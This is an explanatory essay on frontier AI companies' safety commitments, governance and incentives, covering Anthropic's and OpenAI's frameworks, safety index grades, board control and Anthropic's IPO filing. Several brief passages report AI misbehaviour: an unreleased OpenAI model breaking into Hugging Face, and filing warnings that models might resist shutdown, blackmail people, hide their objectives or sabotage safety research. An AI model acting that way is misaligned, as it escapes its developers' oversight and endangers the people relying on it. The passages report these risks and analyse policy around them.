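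In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from someone at Anthropic, replies that the policy always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

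The defence is right about the text, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly instead of quietly ignoring it. But a promise gives rivals little reason to compete less hard if the company can withdraw it before it has to sacrifice anything to keep it.

Anthropic did add new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve. It also publishes goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. One was to build an internal method that finds ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but meeting such a goal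 doesn't require giving up a product.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, dates from 15 April 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI explained that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first:

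1. confirm that the risks in the world had really changed,
2. admit publicly that it was making an adjustment,
3. check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter in one way than Anthropic's later terms. OpenAI has to wait for a rival to release something dangerous, whereas Anthropic can go ahead if it expects a rival to catch up soon.

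The third condition is weak because several companies can each meet it while adding to the number of poorly protected models. Suppose a careless company releases a model that can help with cyberattacks. A second company could reasonably conclude that releasing a similar model adds little danger, since attackers already have one. A third and a fourth could conclude the same, and the public would end up with four poorly protected models instead of one. The fourth condition only stops a company's standards from falling below those of the least careful company.

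Other changes in the 2025 version had less to do with rivals. OpenAI had previously required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that these were now voluntary. But ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearly better than the old one, because its account of how tests and safeguards fit together made more sense and it covered the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the old version had barely mentioned. The review still called the new version "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

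The thresholds still affect what OpenAI does. On 1 September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this level requires stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the whole framework in August, after Astra's abilities became clear and another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both are good reasons to rewrite a safety policy, regardless of competition.

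Outsiders can't easily tell who enforces it, though. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly has a panel of experts grade AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the panel found that four of the five companies with frameworks had weakened their pledges to hold back:

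| Company | What happened to the promise to hold back | Who can stop a model? | Grade for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Now depends on what competitors do | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | B- |
| **OpenAI** | May adjust its requirements if a rival is careless | Leaders, who can override the safety advisory group | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | Has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments | Unclear | C |
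| **Meta** | Has weakened its pause commitments | The framework gives the board no power over releases | C- |
| **xAI** | Has thresholds, but no procedure linking them to releases | Nobody defined | D |

Google DeepMind and Meta improved their frameworks in other ways. DeepMind extended its policy to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta described in more detail how its models might cause harm. Both companies became more thorough about identifying dangers but promised less about how they would respond to them.

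xAI is missing from the list of companies that retreated, but this is no credit to it. A developer whose thresholds never obliged it to hold anything back has little to retreat from.

### What independent graders found

The Seoul signatories' easiest promise was to publish a safety framework. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, broke that promise and still hadn't published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

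It is harder to tell whether the other companies did what their frameworks promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

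The *AI Safety Index* looks at conduct as well as documents. Its seven reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, from safety tests to protection for whistleblowers, and graded each company in six areas. The overall score is the average, on a scale where an A is worth 4:

| Company | Score | Grade | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.66 | C+ | None |
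| **OpenAI** | 2.28 | C | Down |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2.01 | C | None |
| **Meta** | 1.32 | D+ | Up |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 | D- | Down |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 | D- | None |
| **xAI** | 0.65 | F | Down |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 | F | Down |
| **Mistral** | 0.33 | F | New |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade got a worse one, and only Meta improved. Some of this may reflect changes in the index, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military work. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is also small enough that different reviewers might have reversed it. (The index itself is inconsistent about OpenAI, with a C in the table and a C+ in the text.)

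The grades partly measure openness, since the reviewers relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify what companies told them. They also partly measure agreement with the institute's outlook. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The index isn't a fully independent check on Stelling and colleagues either, because the indicators for its framework grades came from their organisation, SaferAI.

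Still, some of the findings don't depend on subjective grading. In 2023 GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, surveyed experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 98% of respondents backed practices such as third-party audits. The companies therefore can't plausibly say that nobody had told them what good practice was. Three years later, the index's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

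### Testing time and missing reports

The Decoder's article on the 2025 framework mentions reports that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

He may be right about part of the work. OpenAI now relies more on automated tests, and a computer can run thousands of them overnight. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people may discover only after using a model for weeks. We can't tell how much of the saved time came from efficiency without knowing what OpenAI stopped doing.

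When testing happens matters as well as how long it lasts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If a model can sabotage research or break out of the company's systems, employees could be exposed to the problem before outside testers have finished looking for it. No other company disclosed anything about this, so OpenAI's rivals may well do the same or worse.

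Companies have also released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, its summary of the model and the tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Outsiders couldn't check the test results while the public was already using the models, though this doesn't show that any company skipped the tests.

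### Is there a race to the top?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also raise standards. He says a careful company attracts good recruits, and its rivals copy its practices to avoid losing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

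The mechanism is plausible because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a frontier developer. But Amodei refers to the practice only as "X", so nobody can check whether or when a rival adopted it. He also has an obvious stake in the theory, which is part of his case for founding Anthropic. He acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

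If he is right, rivals should adopt a practice after a competitor gains from it and before any government requires it. Safety frameworks partly fit this pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both compete with Anthropic for staff, published theirs before the Seoul summit, though DeepMind's came out only days earlier. But governments were already asking about safety, and Meta, for example, wrote up its policies for the British summit in November 2023. Many of the other Seoul signatories published frameworks only after promising governments they would.

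More recently, the law has been a stronger influence. The Future of Life Institute links the latest round of fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that it says explains how its practices align with legal requirements such as California's and the EU's (OpenAI 2026). But voluntary practice helped shape those laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. Early adopters may therefore have raised standards mainly by giving legislators frameworks to copy.

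Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer, are the best recent example of one company following another. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of them, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Rivalry may have helped, but OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, and a White House accord that autumn called for similar steps. It is similarly unclear whether rivalry prompted OpenAI's October revision of its principles for model behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the new version to Anthropic's "constitution" but also notes the growing scrutiny that came before it.

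xAI is a harder case for the theory. It hires from much the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet its overall grade fell to an F.

The practices that spread furthest were mostly documents, tests and rewards for finding flaws. They cost money, but a company can adopt them and still release its model on time. Among the leading companies, the promise to pause did not survive in its original form. Tsoy's model of competition on safety would predict roughly this pattern, since customers and recruits can reward safety practices they see but would not see a catastrophe that a pause had prevented.

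### Was competition the reason?

Companies also revise policies because they learn things, which seems to explain most of Anthropic's 2024 changes. The original thresholds were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet, and it would have been odd to keep a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gives some similar reasons for version 3.0, saying that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, and that a fixed list of safeguards had proved too rigid.

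Those reasons support rewriting the thresholds, but they don't explain why a delay should depend on rivals. A company that had only learned more about risk could promise to stop whenever it judged, on current evidence, that a model was too dangerous. Anthropic promises to stop if it is well ahead or if all its competitors are safe. OpenAI's clause likewise takes effect when a rival behaves badly, though a rival's behaviour isn't new evidence about OpenAI's own model. The wording of both promises is good evidence that competition shaped them, and Anthropic says so outright.

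The evidence is thinner for Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of the companies that retreated from their commitments made them conditional on what competitors do, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI's clause came first, so the order of events doesn't support blaming Anthropic alone.

A company that wanted to keep going for the money, or because its investors insisted, could also use competition as a respectable excuse. One test of its sincerity is whether it makes sacrifices that no rule or rival forces on it. Anthropic has done so at least once since dropping the pledge, by delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks. On 30 November 2026 it also adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines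 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

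## What pressures act on the people and boards inside the companies?

Researchers decide whether to keep working on a model, executives decide when to release it, and directors can in principle overrule the executives. Any of them can believe the industry is moving too fast and still have reasons to carry on.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People who fear AI and work on it anyway often give the replaceability argument as their reason. If an equally able person would take the job, a researcher who turns it down gives up her career without making anyone safer.

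Suppose 1,000 researchers do all the work at the frontier. Each earns $500,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and each would give up $2 million for the field to take one more year to reach AGI. If one leaves for a year and nobody replaces her, AGI arrives about a thousandth of a year later. She would lose $500,000 for a delay worth $2,000 to her, so she stays. As with the hockey players, all the others reason the same way, even though if everyone left for a year, each would lose $500,000 and gain a delay worth $2 million to her.

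Her small share of the work doesn't by itself justify staying, though. Leaving would cause a delay worth $2,000 to each of the 1,000 researchers, or $2 million in total, four times what leaving would cost her. If she cares about her colleagues as much as herself, staying is better only if a replacement would make up more than 75% of her work. If she also counts the people outside the field who would be safer, the threshold rises to nearly 100%.

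So the argument is valid only if the replacement is nearly complete, her refusal wouldn't influence anyone else, and she has nothing much more useful to do. A junior engineer in an ordinary role may meet these conditions, but a leading scientist probably doesn't. Anthropic earned more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the past year, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). This average doesn't show what the company would lose if one person left, but it helps explain why AI companies compete so hard for staff.

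People who work on safety can have a reason to stay, since someone less careful might replace them. Some leave anyway. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Leike announced later that month that he had joined Anthropic, a competing AI developer, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

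Companies use the argument too. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. The argument is most convincing for a company in the middle of the pack. If the leader stops, the frontier doesn't advance until a rival catches up, so the world gains at least that much time.

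The argument also helps explain how someone can keep building a technology that he thinks might kill him. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. If he thinks the risk would be about the same or higher without Anthropic, his fear of dying gives him no reason to stop.

### Pay and the freedom to speak

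Staff at AI companies receive much of their wealth as company shares, and Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public shows how much money this can involve. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven co-founders, including some options. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion.

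Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) that Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who persuades the company to delay a product during that time may lower the value of most of her savings.

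Shares give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company. But a share can't be worth less than nothing, so an employee with $5 million in shares can lose at most $5 million on them, even if the accident costs other people $100 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive for chasing a high share price. They still have an incentive to chase it, because someone who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes may want to spend $20 billion.

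Companies can also use equity to discourage former employees from criticising them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

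The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. All signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

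Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even one that involves no crime, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. But these protections cover employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. They also don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper.

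### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July 2026 a much larger group, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society may need a way to gain time, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

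This closely matches what we would expect if competition explains inaction. The signatories see a danger and want an arrangement that covers everyone, but they don't offer to go first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is in a "deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Some of the most senior people in the industry signed the 2026 statement, including Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief scientist was near the top of the list, whereas the current OpenAI staff who signed the 2024 letter had hidden their names. This probably doesn't show that dissent had become safe, because the 2024 letter demanded concessions from the signatories' own employers, while the 2026 statement asks a government to do something that several of those employers' leaders also want.

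Unlike in a secret ballot, colleagues and bosses can see who signed the statement, and the companies employ many thousands of people who may disagree with it or not care. Signing also required little sacrifice, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down later without committing anyone to slow down now.

The statement may still make coordination easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep racing if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the type that never stops. That is somewhat harder to believe when rivals' chief scientists have publicly said they want to be able to slow down.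 Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem was real but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders foresaw that money might distort their judgement. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a business that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders.

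On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's investors, chief among them Microsoft, pressed the board to reverse its decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

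An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of the limits of a board's power than of a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees work for his successor, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff.

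Many employees owned shares and had been about to sell some of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. They had other reasons to object to Altman's firing, such as loyalty to him and anger that the board had barely explained itself, so we can't tell how much the money mattered.

The revolt also complicates the replaceability argument. Even if the company could have replaced any one engineer, it could not have replaced them all at once, and they organised in a weekend. Staff who wanted to stop a reckless release could in principle make the same threat. That would be harder to organise, though, because in 2023 their financial interests, their loyalties and a rival job offer all gave them reason to join the revolt.

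### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

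On paper, the committee has a stronger power than the old board had, because it can stop a model without dismissing the chief executive. But Altman, or someone he designates, normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to step in to stop a launch that management has already approved and probably wants.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation has a similar motive, since its wealth rises with the value of its stake in OpenAI. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, two months before he called for a pause. He can observe meetings of the commercial board but has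 no vote.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, designed a different safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members, up to five people with no financial stake in the company, choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business, but says it can, for example, ensure that leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives".

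The trust's power was meant to grow. It would first choose one of five directors and later three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust could fill four of seven seats, a majority, but one of the four was empty. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

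The flotation changed the balance again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October, describes a new special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven founders holds it. The Legal 500 compared seven versions of the filing and found that the first confidential draft had no such share. The founders' power has no fixed expiry date, but it ends once enough of them have left. If they can't agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to those of the other shareholders.

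| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| **Choosing four of the seven directors** | The trust, though it may need consent for one of them |
| **Choosing the other three, and general shareholder votes** | The founders, with 50.1% |
| **Dismissing the chief executive** | The board, since the trust can only replace directors |
| **Releasing a dangerous model** | The chief executive and one other officer, under the company's safety policy |
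| **Overruling the trust** | Possibly the founders and employees together |

The doubt about the fourth director comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of a CTV News story compiled partly by AI. According to this summary, the trust nominates the director with the potentially decisive vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders are likely to control that committee. The claim needs a better source, but other evidence fits it. The cover of the filing says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. And Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

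Before the flotation, AI Lab Watch argued that shareholders could apparently override, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to be sure. The analysis by loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must lie in the trust's agreement, which isn't public.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing's cover is consistent with this. It confirms the founders' 50.1% and creates a class of employee shares that vote "only on certain limited matters", but it doesn't list those matters, so it doesn't settle the question. If he is right, the people with the most money at stake could together overrule the body that Anthropic chose for having no financial stake. OpenAI's staff and investors did something similar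 in 2023 without any legal right to do so.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee gives this view some support, since it consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, neither of whom is an AI researcher. But a drug executive knows what it is like to test a valuable product for years and then abandon it. The trust's independence is also hard to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen nothing in the filing that explicitly required managers to defer to the board over a dangerous release.

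The law does little to fill that gap, because it allows Anthropic's board to put safety first but hardly forces it to. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and courts give directors wide discretion.

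Other developers have no comparable check. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting shares, and Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The founders of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also hold most of its votes. None of these companies lets an outside body with a safety mission choose its directors.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Many are routine warnings about hackers or lawsuits, but Anthropic also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation.

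The warnings about recursive self-improvement matter most here. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to find, and that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

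NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic tells investors its public purpose may lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a stronger warning that Anthropic's structure could produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who buys shares after reading these warnings can't easily complain if the company later holds back a model.

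But Mowshowitz finds the opposite pressure in the same document. On his reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If so, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on a process that it also says could leave too little time for safety work. A long pause in automated research would then cost the company much more than a delay to one product.

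He also accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger and mentioning existential risk only briefly. But the passages that Nolan and CBS News quote are more specific than he suggests, particularly about models that hide their objectives. He has a better case about how willing the company sounds to make sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic warns about abandoned opportunities without specifying which ones or how large a loss it would accept.

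The length of the warnings is weaker evidence than it seems. Jay Ritter, an expert on flotations, told CBS News that companies listing their shares commonly disclose a long list of risks. Warning investors about a risk also makes a company harder to sue if that risk materialises. Still, Anthropic's leaders can't later claim that nobody foresaw these dangers, as Summers more or less did when he spoke to the inquiry into the 2008 crisis.

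### Do money and scrutiny make a company safer?

Anthropic's leaders say they need commercial success to do their safety work, since they must have frontier models to test them. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise sounds firmer than the company's written policy, which makes a delay depend partly on its rivals.

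The accounts offer some support for his claim about money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the flotation. Its commitments to buy and lease, nearly all of them for computing, come to $69.8 billion over the next 12 months. The cash, investments and expected proceeds could cover three years of commitments at that rate without any revenue, though Anthropic would also have salaries to pay. So it could afford to hold a model back for some months.

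Anthropic's total commitments are about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the third quarter of 2026. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has to grow enormously to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, and it would be under that pressure even if it had no competitors. Its finances also mean that investors' money, more than profits, has paid for its safety work so far.

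The founders' votes should give the company some protection from those investors, who can't replace the board to force a release. Anthropic has also given up business on principle. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because that could include mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could drive away other customers. But the company could refuse one customer and keep selling to the rest, whereas a long pause would threaten all of its future sales.

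Supporters of flotations also argue that listed companies face more scrutiny. These companies have to publish audited accounts and can be sued for misleading investors. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, which could help someone who knows that a company lied to investors about its safety tests. Anthropic's drafts suggest that the regulator's questions have some effect. A boast in them about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" does not appear in the public version, and The Legal 500 infers that officials had objected.

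That scrutiny was about sales, though. Securities regulators check whether investors are properly informed, not whether a model is safe, and investors mainly care about harm that affects the share price. Anthropic warns that the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover. It could also exceed the company's value, and shareholders would not pay the difference.

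Founder control can also work against safety, because it protects founders from shareholders who want more caution as well as from those who want more profit. For years Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes left them no realistic way to force the company to act. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

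## Why do governments act late on dangers that have not yet done harm?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the US government because no company wanted to slow down alone. A government can impose one rule on all of them. But politicians need votes, they know less than the companies about the technology being built, and they have to decide before the evidence is available. Any of these can delay a law even when everyone in office accepts that the danger is real.

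### Do voters reward prevention?

Natural disasters are useful for studying this question because governments spend money both before and after them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. For each of the five elections from 1988 to 2004, they divided spending from the previous three years into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake plans.

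Some counties always favour one party, and some years are bad for any party in power. Healy and Malhotra therefore gave each county and each election its own baseline, and adjusted for disaster damage and the previous result for the president's party. They then checked whether that party did better than expected in counties where it had spent more.

Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, which works out nationally to roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

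Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, cut disaster damage in the next election cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also outlast a presidential term. Healy and Malhotra assumed that they lose 6% of their effect each year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, which brings the total value of a dollar spent to about $15. This is an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project would probably return less. Despite these returns, the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

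The paper's title suggests short-sighted voters as the explanation, but its tests don't fit that well. If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before an election should have had a bigger effect than spending over three years, and it didn't. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Who received the money did matter, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not.

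That is discouraging for AI policy. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe gives nobody money, and if it works, voters see nothing happen. Even after a disaster, they might reward a government more for compensating the victims than for preventing the next one.

Later survey research found that people in fire-prone parts of California and on hurricane coasts were no more willing to support preparedness spending than people who faced little danger. People in a hurricane's path have the most to gain from preparing for it, so this finding complicates the idea that voters simply follow their own interests. It is also a reason to doubt that a first serious AI accident would make the public demand prevention.

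But AI may be a more prominent issue than flood defences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's congressional elections, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result includes voters who were angry about a nearby data centre as well as those who feared losing control of AI. Still, if politicians believe that AI loses them votes, they have a reason to act that the presidents in Healy and Malhotra's study lacked.

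### What can governments see inside the companies?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to publish. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told British MPs on the House of Commons business committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company used its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it, and outside evaluators had no guaranteed access to check.

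Governments have set up specialist bodies to find out more:

| Body | Can it compel developers to cooperate? | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | No | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | No | $300 million over three years, if Congress agrees |
| **EU AI Office** | Yes | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models |

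The British figure comes from The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute is internationally known for testing the most powerful models before their release, but it depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing such models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed its tests by 12 October, including some on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

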